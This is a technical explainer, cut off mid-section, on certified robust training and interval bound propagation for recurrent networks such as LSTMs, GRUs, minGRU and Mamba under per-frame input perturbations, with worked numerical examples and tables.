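# Certified training for sequence models under perturbations over time

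## Recurrent models, altered frames and two kinds of robust training

Certified training trains a neural network so that, for many inputs, one can prove its prediction will not change if the input is altered within a stated limit. It grew out of work on adversarial examples, inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but that a network gets wrong. Researchers first found them in image classifiers. Networks that read sequences, such as text, speech or sensor recordings, have the same weakness, and an attacker can alter a sequence at every step. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speech classifier that labels a slightly altered recording of "stop" as "go".

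The older defence is adversarial training. An attack program searches for harmful changes to each training input, and the network trains on whatever the program finds. This often helps, but a failed search doesn't rule out harmful changes that the program never tried. Certified training computes an upper limit on the loss over all the allowed changes and trains the network to lower that limit. For sequence models, most of the evidence comes from small recurrent networks, with 32 or 64 units, that classify short texts by sentiment or toxicity. Whether the results carry over to much larger models is mostly unknown.

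### The recurrence

A recurrent network reads a sequence x₁, …, xₙ one piece at a time. Each piece is a frame. The network keeps a list of numbers, its state h, and updates it at every step by the same rule:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), starting from h₀ = 0.

After the last frame, a linear layer turns the final state hₙ into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Since f is the same at every step, the network can handle sequences of any length.

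In the simplest version, f multiplies the new frame and the old state by weight matrices, adds the results and applies the tanh function to each entry, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out that this rule overwrites the whole state at every step. This version is also hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal usually fades as it passes back through many steps.

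Gates are the standard way to help a recurrent network remember. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current frame and the previous state, that scales another quantity. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second list of numbers, the memory cell. Its forget gate scales the old memory, its input gate scales the new content added to it, and its output gate scales how much of the memory enters hₜ. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate memory cell. Its update gate blends the old state with a newly computed candidate, and its reset gate scales how much of the old state is used to compute that candidate. Papers differ on the direction of the update gate. For Chung and colleagues, a value near 1 means "replace the old state", while in other papers it means "keep it". Gates also multiply one altered quantity by another, and these products are awkward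 to bound.

LSTMs date from 1997 and GRUs from 2014. Transformers have since displaced them in most large systems, but recurrence has come back. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) presents minLSTM and minGRU, simplified versions whose gates no longer depend on the previous state, so they can be trained in parallel. Their performance is surprisingly close to that of modern models. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) write minGRU and Mamba, another recent recurrent layer, in the same form, hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The network computes the decay aₜ, a number between 0 and 1, and the new content uₜ from nearby inputs alone. The worked example below is the simplest case of this form.

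### What a frame is

In text, a frame is usually a word vector, the list of numbers that stands for a word. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, use ready-made vectors of 50 or 300 numbers. Their attacker may add small amounts to those numbers directly, so an altered frame need not match any real word. (Replacing one word by another is a different kind of change, with a section of its own later.)

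For speech, Ryou and colleagues take recordings of spoken digits, sampled 8,000 times a second, and cut them into frames of 256 samples, or 32 milliseconds. A new frame starts every 200 samples, so neighboring frames overlap. Preprocessing reduces each frame to ten numbers describing its energy in different frequency bands, and the average clip has 14.7 frames. Here the attacker alters the raw sound, before preprocessing. The largest change they test on this data is 70 decibels below the clip's loudest sample, or about one three-thousandth of its amplitude. Their sensor data come from a set of human activity recordings, with acceleration and rotation speed each measured on three axes 50 times a second. Each frame is a half-second window of 25 readings, with six numbers per reading.

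### Changing one frame or every frame

The radius ε is the most that the attacker may add to or subtract from any coordinate of a frame. Write B(xₜ) for the set of all versions of frame xₜ within that limit. It is a box centred on xₜ. Two perturbation sets follow, depending on how many frames the attacker may touch:

S₁ = all sequences (x₁, …, x′ₜ, …, xₙ) with x′ₜ in B(xₜ) for a single position t, and every other frame unchanged

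S₂ = B(x₁) × B(x₂) × … × B(xₙ)

S₁ is the one-frame set, in which the attacker alters a single frame of their choice. S₂ is the all-frame set, in which every frame can vary independently within its own box.

S₁ is a proper subset of S₂ when the sequence has at least two frames and ε is above zero. Every sequence in S₁ is also in S₂, because an unchanged frame lies in its own box, but a sequence with two altered frames is in S₂ and not in S₁. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee proved for S₂ also holds for S₁, while one proved only for S₁ does not necessarily hold for the rest of S₂. S₂ also contains every attack that alters only some of the frames.

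For a review of 20 words, each represented by a 50-number vector, a one-frame attack can change 50 numbers at a time and an all-frame attack can change all 1,000. This difference matters in practice because, as Zhang and colleagues note, common attacks on text classifiers keep altering more words until the label flips, while the earlier certified defences for recurrent networks covered only one altered frame.

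A network with a single number as its state shows how the changes add up. Let

hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + xₜ,

let the inputs be (0, 0, 0.2), and let the label be the sign of h₃. Unrolling the rule gives h₃ = 0.64x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃, which is 0.2 here, so the label is positive. Now set ε = 0.1.

| Frames the attacker may alter | Largest change in h₃ | Lowest h₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.064 | 0.136 | holds |
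| Second only | 0.080 | 0.120 | holds |
| Third only | 0.100 | 0.100 | holds |
| Second and third | 0.180 | 0.020 | holds |
| All three | 0.244 | −0.044 | can flip |

Changing a single frame moves h₃ by at most 0.1, so the label cannot change anywhere in S₁. It can change in S₂, where the inputs (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1) are all within the limit and give successive states of −0.1, −0.18 and −0.044. In this example, the attacker must alter all three frames to change the label.

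The label stays the same under any one-frame change smaller than 0.2, but if every frame can change, it is safe only up to about 0.082 per frame. This gap widens with sequence length. With a carry-over factor a and n frames, changing every frame by up to ε can move the last state by ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹), which approaches 5ε for a = 0.8 as n grows. Adding a long run of zeros before the same three inputs would therefore lower the safe all-frame radius towards 0.04 and leave the one-frame radius at 0.2. A longer memory (a closer to 1) widens the gap further. In real networks, a gate can shut off an early frame entirely, or a change can grow as it passes through the state, so the length alone doesn't determine the ratio between the two radii.

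### Training against the worst allowed input

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that rises as the network's scores move away from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside this problem. For each training pair (x, y) the adversary first picks the worst input x′ in the perturbation set S, and the weights then have to do well on that:

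minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in S of L(θ, x′, y) ].

For a recurrent network, S can be S₁ or S₂. The inner maximum is hard to compute. Even deciding whether any allowed change flips the label is NP-complete, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey, *SoK*. All known exact methods can require an amount of computation that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Training would need an answer for every example at every pass, so in practice everyone replaces the maximum with something easier to compute.

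Adversarial training substitutes the loss at a bad input that an attack has found. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at some point in S, often a random one, and repeats one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each input coordinate must move to increase the loss. The attack moves every coordinate by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then returns the result to S. If S is a box, Π clips any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value. In a recurrent network, the gradient is propagated back through all the time steps, so one update can change every frame.

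In the three-frame example with α = 0.04, PGD starts from the unaltered inputs and lowers each one by 0.04 per step. The third step brings the total to 0.12, which the projection cuts back to 0.1, the true worst case. PGD reaches it so easily because the example is linear. With tanh and gates, PGD can stop at a local maximum even when S contains a worse input.

To test whether PGD misses much worse inputs, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss, but conceded that their search could have missed isolated, much higher peaks. They tested image classifiers, so the evidence for recurrent networks is indirect.

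Certified training approaches the maximum from above. Take the score of the correct class minus the score of some wrong class, and call this the margin. If every margin stays positive over all of S, no allowed change flips the label. A verifier, meaning a program that computes sound bounds, works out a value that each margin cannot fall below anywhere in S. (The next section explains how, using intervals.) Feeding those lowest values into the loss gives the certified loss, which no allowed input can exceed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the two substitutes side by side, and they bracket the quantity that one would like to minimise:

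loss at the input PGD found ≤ true largest loss ≤ certified loss.

In the small example, the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−h₃)), is 0.598 for the unaltered input and 0.715 for the true worst input. A weak attack that alters only the last two frames would reach h₃ = 0.02 and a loss of 0.683, and the label would still appear safe. A loose verifier that can prove only that h₃ stays above −0.1 would give a certified loss of 0.744.

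If training lowers the certified loss to some value, the true worst loss can be no higher. Lowering the attack's loss doesn't guarantee this, because the attack may keep missing the worst input. However, some of the certified loss (0.029 in this example) is slack in the verifier's bound. Training reduces this slack too, by favoring weights that are easy to bound, which may not be the weights that classify best.

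### What the three accuracies measure

Papers report up to three figures for a trained classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has altered them. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every input in the perturbation set correctly.

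The figure one actually wants is none of these. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed change produces an error, and computing it would mean solving the NP-complete problem for each one. The reported figures do confine it. An input with a valid proof has no harmful change, so it counts towards true robust accuracy. An input with no harmful change survives any attack, so it counts towards accuracy under attack. Therefore

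certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The inequality is guaranteed only if all the figures refer to the same network, test inputs and perturbation set, and the proofs are correct. Xie and Alanwar qualify the last condition by noting that their certificates hold for the network in exact arithmetic, which differs slightly from the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network.

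True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack, so a small gap between the two gives a close estimate of it. Zhang and colleagues report such a case for a 32-unit LSTM on film reviews, which they trained with their certified method against changes of up to 0.03 in every frame. Its clean accuracy is 73.94%, its accuracy under PGD is 67.61% and its certified accuracy is 65.29%. Taken at face value, these figures place its true robust accuracy within a range of about two percentage points.

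There is reason to doubt these figures, however. The same paper reports an accuracy of 56.80% for this LSTM under a stronger attack, a tool that tries many combinations of attack methods and loss functions. That is below the certified accuracy, which cannot happen if both measurements are sound and cover the same set. All eight networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with their method and tested with this tool show the same conflict. The gap is largest for a network for toxic comments, which has a certified accuracy of 76.41% but an accuracy of only 36.56% under the stronger attack. The attack may have used perturbations outside the allowed set or run on different test inputs, or some of the proofs may be wrong.

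The same conflict appears in the results for a plain recurrent network that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD. It keeps 67.00% accuracy under PGD and only 29.54% under the stronger attack. This gap would illustrate how an attack can overstate a model's robustness, but the network's certified accuracy is listed as 49.82%, and certified accuracy should not exceed accuracy under any attack it covers. Until someone reruns both measurements on the same inputs, the exact figures from this paper deserve some caution, including those that later sections use.

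Li and colleagues point out that a verifier can fail to prove an input safe either because the network is fragile there or because the verifier's bounds are too loose, and the failure alone does not show which. An altered input that the network gets wrong would show that it is fragile, but finding one takes an attack rather than a verifier. Low certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. For example, one of the GRUs that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD has a certified accuracy of 0.12% on film reviews and an accuracy of 64.56% under PGD, so its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two.

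Looseness on that scale does occur. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several verifiers on one network for handwritten digits, using 200 test images and a limit on the total Euclidean size of the change. Four established verifiers certified 0% of the images, three of them after about five minutes of computing per image. The paper's new verifier certified 79.5%, and PGD attacks showed that at most 84% could be certified. A crude calculation that multiplies together the most each layer can stretch its input certified 77% in about a second. The four verifiers that failed had replaced the round perturbation set with a box around it, whose corners lie much farther out. The size of the gap may be unusual, because this was an image network without recurrence and Chiu and colleagues had trained it to have small stretch factors.

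Recurrent networks show the same effect, though less strongly. Ryou and colleagues cut images of digits into four frames, fed them to an LSTM and allowed a change of up to 0.013 in every frame. Their verifier proved 39% of the correctly classified test images safe with its faster setting, and 89% on the same network with a slower setting that adjusts its bounds to each image.

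## Passing intervals through a recurrent network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves a lower limit on the margin with the least computation of any method. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains that number whatever the attacker does within the perturbation limit. The calculation starts from the box around each frame, follows the network's order of operations, and ends with an interval for each class score. Every operation needs a sound rule, meaning one whose output interval contains every value the operation can produce from its input intervals. A chain of sound rules is also sound, so the final intervals contain the class scores for every sequence in the all-frame set S₂.

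IBP is fast because it needs only the intervals for the latest state, so the work per frame stays the same however long the sequence is. However, the intervals can be far too wide, and the excess width can grow at each recurrent step.

### Three rules

One can write an interval by its two ends, [l, u], or by its centre and radius, μ ± r. The second form suits affine maps, which multiply a vector by fixed weights and add a constant. If the vector v has centre μ and radius r, with one entry per coordinate, then Wv + b has

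centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute values appear because the attacker can push each coordinate in whichever direction raises the result. If p is 1 ± 0.1 and q is 0.5 ± 0.2, for example, then 2p − q is 1.5 ± 0.4.

An increasing function takes its minimum and maximum over an interval at the two endpoints. The sigmoid σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which computes the gates, therefore maps [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)], and tanh maps it to [tanh(l), tanh(u)].

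Those two rules are enough for many image classifiers, where Gowal and colleagues used them in 2018. Gates also need a rule for multiplying two uncertain numbers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) supplied one in order to bound LSTMs. The smallest and largest possible products always occur at endpoints of the two intervals, so the rule computes all four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, which gives [−4, 8]. If one factor is a gate, and therefore positive, the signs of the other factor's endpoints determine which two products are needed.

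Each rule gives the exact range of a single output when its inputs can vary independently, but the box for several outputs together can be too large. In the example above, p + q and p − q both have radius 0.3, and the box for the pair includes the corner where both are at their highest. No input reaches that corner, because p + q is highest when q is high and p − q is highest when q is low, but the bounds for the next operation must still cover it.

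### An LSTM, line by line

An LSTM first computes four weighted sums of the new frame x and the old state h, one for each gate and one for the new content g. Each sum has the form p = Wₓx + Wₕh + b with its own weights. The rest of the update is

i = σ(pᵢ), f = σ(p_f), o = σ(pₒ), g = tanh(p_g)

c′ = f·c + i·g

h′ = o·tanh(c′)

where i, f and o are the input, forget and output gates, c is the old memory cell, and all products are entry by entry.

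The affine rule gives intervals for the four sums. If every coordinate of the frame has radius ε and the old state has radius r, each sum has radius |Wₓ|ε**1** + |Wₕ|r, where **1** is a vector of ones. The rule for increasing functions then gives intervals for i, f, o and g. The product rule gives intervals for f·c and i·g, and adding their lower ends and their upper ends gives the interval for c′. Applying tanh to the ends of that interval, then using the product rule again to multiply by o, gives the interval for h′. The intervals for c′ and h′ go into the next step.

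Consider an LSTM with a single unit, in which every gate depends on the sum p = x + h, with i = o = σ(p), f = σ(−p) and g = tanh(p). It starts from h = c = 0 and receives the frames 1 and −0.5, each of which the attacker can change by up to 0.1. Without an attack, the final hidden state h is 0.108.

| Quantity | Interval, step 1 | Interval, step 2 | True range, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | [0.900, 1.100] | [−0.266, 0.003] | [−0.266, 0.003] |
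| i and o | [0.711, 0.750] | [0.434, 0.501] | [0.434, 0.501] |
| f | [0.250, 0.289] | [0.499, 0.566] | [0.499, 0.566] |
| g | [0.716, 0.800] | [−0.260, 0.003] | [−0.260, 0.003] |
| c′ | [0.509, 0.601] | [0.124, 0.342] | [0.175, 0.301] |
| h′ | [0.334, 0.403] | [0.053, 0.165] | [0.075, 0.147] |

At the first step the intervals are exact, because the old memory is zero and every remaining term increases with x. At the second step the memory interval is 73% wider than the true range. Its upper end, 0.566 × 0.601 + 0.501 × 0.003, combines values that cannot occur together. The forget gate reaches 0.566 only if p is −0.266, while the input gate and the new content reach their highest values only if p is 0.003. The old memory is 0.601 only if the attacker raised the first frame, but p is −0.266 only if the attacker lowered it.

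An interval stores only a lower and an upper bound, so when several quantities depend on the same state, IBP treats them as if they could vary independently. For example, s − s is always zero, but for s in [−1, 1] IBP returns [−2, 2].

One such loss is avoidable at the output layer, because both scores in a margin depend on the same final state. Suppose a state coordinate has radius 0.1 and enters the two scores with weights 1.0 and 0.8. Bounding the scores separately lowers the guaranteed margin by 0.18. Subtracting the weights first, and then applying the affine rule to the difference, lowers it by 0.02. Xie and Alanwar note that Gowal and colleagues already did this for image classifiers, though Xie and Alanwar bound the scores separately in their own measurements, discussed below.

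### What changes for a GRU

A GRU has fewer lines but one extra product inside the tanh:

z = σ(p_z), r = σ(pᵣ)

n = tanh(Wₓx + b + r·(Wₕh + bₕ))

h′ = (1 − z)·n + z·h

Here r is the reset gate, n is the candidate, and z is the update gate, with z near 1 keeping the old state. The first two lines follow the same rules as before, with a product for the reset gate.

The last line needs more care because z appears in it twice. Suppose n and h are both exactly 0.5 and z lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The new state is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5, so it is 0.5 for any z. But bounding the two products separately gives [0.2, 0.3] for each and [0.4, 0.6] for their sum.

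Xie and Alanwar avoid this by treating the whole line as a single operation. A weighted average rises with n and with h, and it is linear in z. Its lower end is therefore the smaller of the two values obtained by setting n and h to their lower ends and z to each of its ends. The upper end works the same way. In the example, this rule returns exactly 0.5. The rule also keeps every state interval of a GRU inside [−1, 1], since an average of numbers in that range stays within it. But z, r and n all depend on the same previous state, and the rule does not account for that dependence.

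### How the radius grows from step to step

In a plain recurrent network, hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b), the radius that enters the tanh at step t is

|Wₓ|ε**1** + |Wₕ|rₜ₋₁.

The first term is the uncertainty of the new frame, and the second is the old uncertainty after one more pass through the recurrent weights. Tanh never increases a radius, because its slope is at most 1, and it shrinks the radius a lot where the curve is flat.

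When the state is a single number and the weight is fixed, this recursion gives an exact bound. In the three-frame example from the previous section, the final radius is 0.244, which is the largest change an attacker can cause.

With two or more state coordinates, the absolute values in |Wₕ| start to matter. Xie and Alanwar show this with a linear recurrence that has no gates and no tanh:

hₜ = Uhₜ₋₁ + bxₜ, with U = 0.6 [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], b = (0.5, 0.5) and xₜ anywhere in [−ε, ε].

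The matrix U turns a vector by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, or about 0.849. Each frame adds a vector of length at most ε/√2. The true state therefore has length at most

(ε/√2)(1 + 0.849 + 0.849² + …) = ε / (√2(1 − 0.6√2)) ≈ 4.67ε,

no matter how many frames the attacker changes.

Now follow the box. Every entry of |U| is 0.6, so if both coordinates have radius α, then after the next step both have radius 0.6α + 0.6α + 0.5ε = 1.2α + 0.5ε. Starting from zero, this gives

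radius after t steps = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

The true state shrinks by 15% per step before the new frame comes in, while the box grows by 20%. The table compares the box with the farthest each coordinate can actually move, in multiples of ε.

| Step | True reach, first coordinate | True reach, second coordinate | Box radius, both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
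| 3 | 1.46 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 12.98 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 2.58 | 93.34 |

The excess comes from states that the box contains but no input can produce, as the second step shows. After one frame, the possible states form a diagonal line from (−0.5ε, −0.5ε) to (0.5ε, 0.5ε). The smallest box around that line is a square, which also contains the unreachable corner (0.5ε, −0.5ε). U turns the line horizontal, so the line adds nothing to the second coordinate. But U also moves the unreachable corner to (0, −0.6ε), so the box must stretch by 0.6ε in a direction that the first frame does not affect. The next box also has unreachable corners, and so on.

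This is the wrapping effect, which Xie and Alanwar trace to Ramon Moore's 1966 book on interval analysis. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) find it in ordinary layered networks too, and reduce it with forms of arithmetic that keep some relations between coordinates. Zonotopes and linear relaxations, covered in the next section, also keep such relations. A recurrent network applies similar weights at every step, so the excess can compound throughout the sequence.

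After k further steps, the true effect of a frame depends on |Uᵏ|, the absolute values of a product, while the box uses |U|ᵏ, the product of the absolute values, which is at least as large in every entry. The two are equal if nothing cancels in the matrix multiplication, but in wide networks a lot usually does. For example, if a state has 64 units and every recurrent weight is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the matrix has a long-run growth factor of roughly 0.8 per step, so changes eventually die out. But each row of absolute values sums to 6.4, so without the flattening effect of tanh the box radius would grow by a factor of 6.4 at every step.

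When a pair of coordinates rotates by an angle θ and shrinks by a factor λ, each step multiplies the box's width by λ(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which can be as much as 1.41λ. If a disk bounds the pair instead, each step multiplies its radius by exactly λ, because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape. For a recurrence with fixed rotations and a single input per pair, Xie and Alanwar prove that the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the true reach.

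The researchers also tested both shapes on two trained sentiment classifiers whose state coordinates rotate in pairs. In each layer, 86% or 87% of the pairs had a box growth factor of at least 1, though every pair was contracting. They measured looseness as the loss of margin computed from the bound, divided by the loss that the worst tiny change would actually cause. With the same weights and the same film reviews of up to 512 words, the median looseness was above 10⁶⁵ for boxes and between 5,000 and 6,000 for disks. Even the disk bounds are very loose, but their looseness stayed about the same when the researchers put thousands of words of neutral text before the review.

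### Cells that contract while their intervals expand

An LSTM's gates and tanh keep its hidden state between −1 and 1, so the intervals can't grow forever. But they can still widen to the full range from −1 to 1, which rules out no possible value of the state.

Xie and Alanwar build an LSTM with two units that fails in this way. They set the input and output gates to about 0.9997 and the forget gate to about 0.0003, whatever the input, and use the matrix U from above to compute the new content. A small change to the state shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 per step, but the interval at first grows by a factor of 1.20 and levels off only when tanh becomes flat. For any ε above zero, the final width is at least 0.943.

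For ε = 0.01, the interval reaches half of that limiting radius after 14 steps and ends up 0.961 wide, while the true states can differ by at most 0.093. For ε = 10⁻⁸, it reaches half of the limiting radius after 90 steps. Because the interval grows exponentially, making ε a million times smaller delays this by only 76 steps.

The gates in this construction are constant, so all of the loss comes from wrapping. In an ordinary LSTM or GRU, the gates add the problem of shared inputs. The one-unit LSTM from the table is an example. With the frames at their unaltered values, a small change in h₁ affects the memory c₂ through three paths. The multiplier is 0.460 through the new content, −0.032 through the input gate, and −0.139 through the forget gate. The true effect is the sum of these, 0.289, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 0.630.

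The same calculation works for a whole cell. For very small changes, a matrix J describes how a change in the old state affects the new one. Each entry of J is a sum over all the routes from one number in the old state to one in the new state, and the routes can have opposite signs. IBP uses another matrix, M, whose entries add up the same routes without their signs, so each entry of M is at least as large as the corresponding entry of |J|. Repeated multiplication by J can shrink a change even when repeated multiplication by M enlarges it.

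Xie and Alanwar report a two-unit GRU in which the growth factor is 0.61 for |J| and 1.61 for M. Because even |J| contracts, the difference must come from routes within a single step, not from wrapping between steps. Over 20 steps at those rates, a true change would shrink to about 0.005% of its original size, while its interval would grow about 14,000-fold.

To see how common this is, they measured both growth rates in LSTMs and GRUs trained in the ordinary way on film reviews. Each network had two layers of 64 units, and they trained each type three times. They followed 200 reviews per network, and gave a single word vector a radius of 10⁻¹⁰ to see how long its interval took to fill much of the state's range. The table shows the lowest and highest of the three medians, with logarithmic growth rates converted to factors per word.

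| Network and layer | True change, factor per word | Interval, factor per word | Words until the interval's radius reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, first layer | 0.990 to 0.997 | 1.67 to 1.79 | 39 to 44 |
| LSTM, second layer | 0.975 to 0.991 | 1.51 to 1.60 | 33 to 36 |
| GRU, first layer | 0.83 to 0.89 | 2.17 to 2.31 | 26 to 29 |
| GRU, second layer | 0.989 to 0.993 | 1.17 to 1.19 | 25 to 27 |

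In the median review, every layer shrinks true changes but widens the intervals. The GRU's second layer widens intervals fairly slowly on its own, but its intervals fill their range just as fast as the first layer's because it receives those intervals as input. The contraction is less consistent than the expansion. In one of the LSTMs, the fastest-growing true change grew slightly in the first layer for about a quarter of the reviews.

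These rates make plain IBP nearly useless for such networks. Even with a radius of 10⁻⁸ on every coordinate of every word vector, which is too small to matter to an attacker, it certified none of the 200 reviews for any of the LSTMs or GRUs. IBP also does poorly when only one word is altered, if that word comes early. When the altered word was 16 words before the end, the median radius that IBP could certify was at most 0.012% of the median for a word right next to the end. When the altered word was 128 or more words before the end, IBP certified nothing.

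All these networks had ordinary training. Jia and colleagues point out that training on the interval bounds makes the bounds much tighter. The growth rates above therefore describe the starting point for certified training, and networks may behave quite differently afterward.

### Recurrences that boxes follow exactly

Some recurrences, including Mamba and minGRU, avoid the loss of tightness over time altogether. Both use the update hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where each state coordinate has its own nonnegative decay aₜ and the old state affects neither aₜ nor uₜ, so the recurrence matrix is diagonal and nonnegative. Coordinates don't mix, so no rotation adds unreachable corners to the interval box, and because the decay is never negative, nothing cancels between steps.

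Suppose IBP has found an interval for aₜ and one for uₜ at each step. Xie and Alanwar call these intervals the coefficient boxes. They prove that the recurrence adds no further error, so the interval for hₜ contains exactly the values it can take when each aₜ and uₜ is chosen freely from its interval.

The argument is by induction. The state starts at exactly zero, so both ends of its initial interval are values the state can take. Suppose the upper end of the interval for hₜ₋₁ is also reachable. Then hₜ is largest when hₜ₋₁ takes that value, uₜ is at its largest, and aₜ is at its largest if hₜ₋₁ is positive or its smallest if hₜ₋₁ is negative. These choices are all available at the same time, so the upper end for hₜ is reachable too. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

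For example, let a lie in [0.7, 0.9] and u in [0.9, 1.1] at every step. After one step h lies in [0.9, 1.1], and after two it lies in [1.53, 2.09]. Setting a = 0.7 and u = 0.9 at every step gives the lower end, and setting a = 0.9 and u = 1.1 gives the upper end. A common shortcut tracks a centre and a radius instead of the two ends, and gives the slightly wider interval [1.51, 2.09] after two steps. The difference is negligible for small radii.

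A diagonal, nonnegative matrix is sufficient for boxes to be exact, but not necessary. Boxes are also exact for a full matrix whose entries are all nonnegative, and for a diagonal matrix with negative entries. With fixed matrices and boxes for the new content, the general test, as in the wrapping example, is whether multiplying the matrices' absolute values gives the same result as multiplying the matrices first and then taking absolute values. The two results need to match only where the new content is uncertain.

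The condition about coefficient boxes matters a lot, however, because in minGRU aₜ = 1 − zₜ and uₜ = zₜgₜ both depend on the same gate. If the state and new content are again both exactly 0.5, with z in [0.4, 0.6], the true state stays at 0.5 forever. The coefficient boxes are [0.4, 0.6] for a and [0.2, 0.3] for u. If a and u could vary independently within these boxes, the state could drift down to 0.33 or up to 0.75, and the interval converges to exactly that range. It is much too wide, but it stops growing, and all of the excess comes from computing the boxes for a and u separately.

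Measurements on trained networks fit this picture. Xie and Alanwar tested three kinds of two-layer network with such recurrences, again on film reviews and with ordinary training. The median looseness was roughly 500 to 900 for a layer with fixed decays, 20,000 to 30,000 for minGRU, and 30,000 to 180,000 for Mamba. These factors are very large, but they changed little with length. When the neutral text before the review grew from 256 to 4,096 words, with every word open to change, looseness changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.06. At a radius of 10⁻⁸, IBP certified at least 99.5% of the reviews without the added text, compared with none for the LSTMs and GRUs.

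The effect of distance also reversed. When only one word could change, moving that word from next to the end of the text to 1,024 words earlier raised the median certified radius by a factor of 10 to 18 for Mamba, and by 24 to 58 for the layer with fixed decays. This is desirable because a distant word matters less to the prediction.

The theorem covers one layer at a time, and stacking layers can make the looseness of the bounds depend on distance again. The second layer receives the first layer's state at every position. These states may all depend on the same early word, but IBP treats them as independent. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-layer example in which the effects of one word at successive positions almost cancel but their intervals add up, so the looseness grows at least in proportion to the distance. Their trained networks showed no such growth, but they note that this does not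 follow from any of their theorems.

Four networks of the same kinds that had gone through certified training had lower looseness, between 1.65 and 2.01 at every finite context length tested, so the high looseness is not a fixed property of these layers either.

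## Tighter bounds and what they cost

Intervals become too wide because a box does not record which quantities depend on the same input. A verifier can track this dependence forward through the network, step by step, with a zonotope, or backward from the class scores to the frames with a linear relaxation. Both methods usually give much tighter bounds than IBP but take much more computation. Researchers designed most of the verifiers below to check a trained network, where a minute per input may be acceptable, but that is far too slow for training.

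### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of vectors by a centre and a list of shared error terms:

z = α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_N e_N, with each eᵢ anywhere in [−1, 1].

The vector α₀ is the centre, and each αᵢ gives how far eᵢ moves each coordinate. At the input, every coordinate the attacker can alter has its own error term of size ε. The interval for a coordinate is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute sizes of its error terms.

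A zonotope loses no precision under an affine map. The output Wz + b has centre Wα₀ + b and error terms Wαᵢ, which keep their signs, so opposite effects of the same error term cancel before absolute values are taken. In the wrapping example from the previous section, the state after one frame is (0.5εe₁, 0.5εe₁). The matrix U turns this into (0.6εe₁, 0), and the second frame adds 0.5εe₂ to both coordinates. Their radii are then 1.1ε and 0.5ε, which are the true values, whereas the box gave 1.1ε for both. The zonotope stays exact at every later step. After 20 steps, the first coordinate has a radius of 2.92ε, compared with 93.34ε for the box.

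Curved functions are harder, because the image of a zonotope under tanh is not a zonotope. The usual remedy is to enclose the curve between two parallel lines over the interval [l, u] that its input can take:

kv + c₁ ≤ tanh(v) ≤ kv + c₂.

The output is then kz + (c₁ + c₂)/2, plus a new error term of size (c₂ − c₁)/2 that covers the gap between the lines. *Cert-RNN*, a 2021 verifier by Du, Ji and colleagues, sets k to the slope of the line joining the two ends of the curve, (tanh u − tanh l)/(u − l). Each enclosing line touches the curve where its slope is k, or at an end of the interval if there is no such point inside it.

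For v in [−4, 0], the slope is 0.250. The lower line touches the curve near v = −1.32 and has c₁ = −0.537, while the upper line passes through both ends and has c₂ = 0. The new error term therefore has size 0.269. DeepZ, an earlier verifier, uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends, which is almost zero here, and its new error term has size 0.497.

The gap depends strongly on the width of the input interval:

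| Interval for v | Slope k | Width of tanh's range | Gap between the lines | Gap as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.786 | 0.157 | 0.004 | 2% |
| [0, 1] | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.082 | 11% |
| [0, 2] | 0.482 | 0.964 | 0.283 | 29% |
| [−4, 0] | 0.250 | 0.999 | 0.537 | 54% |

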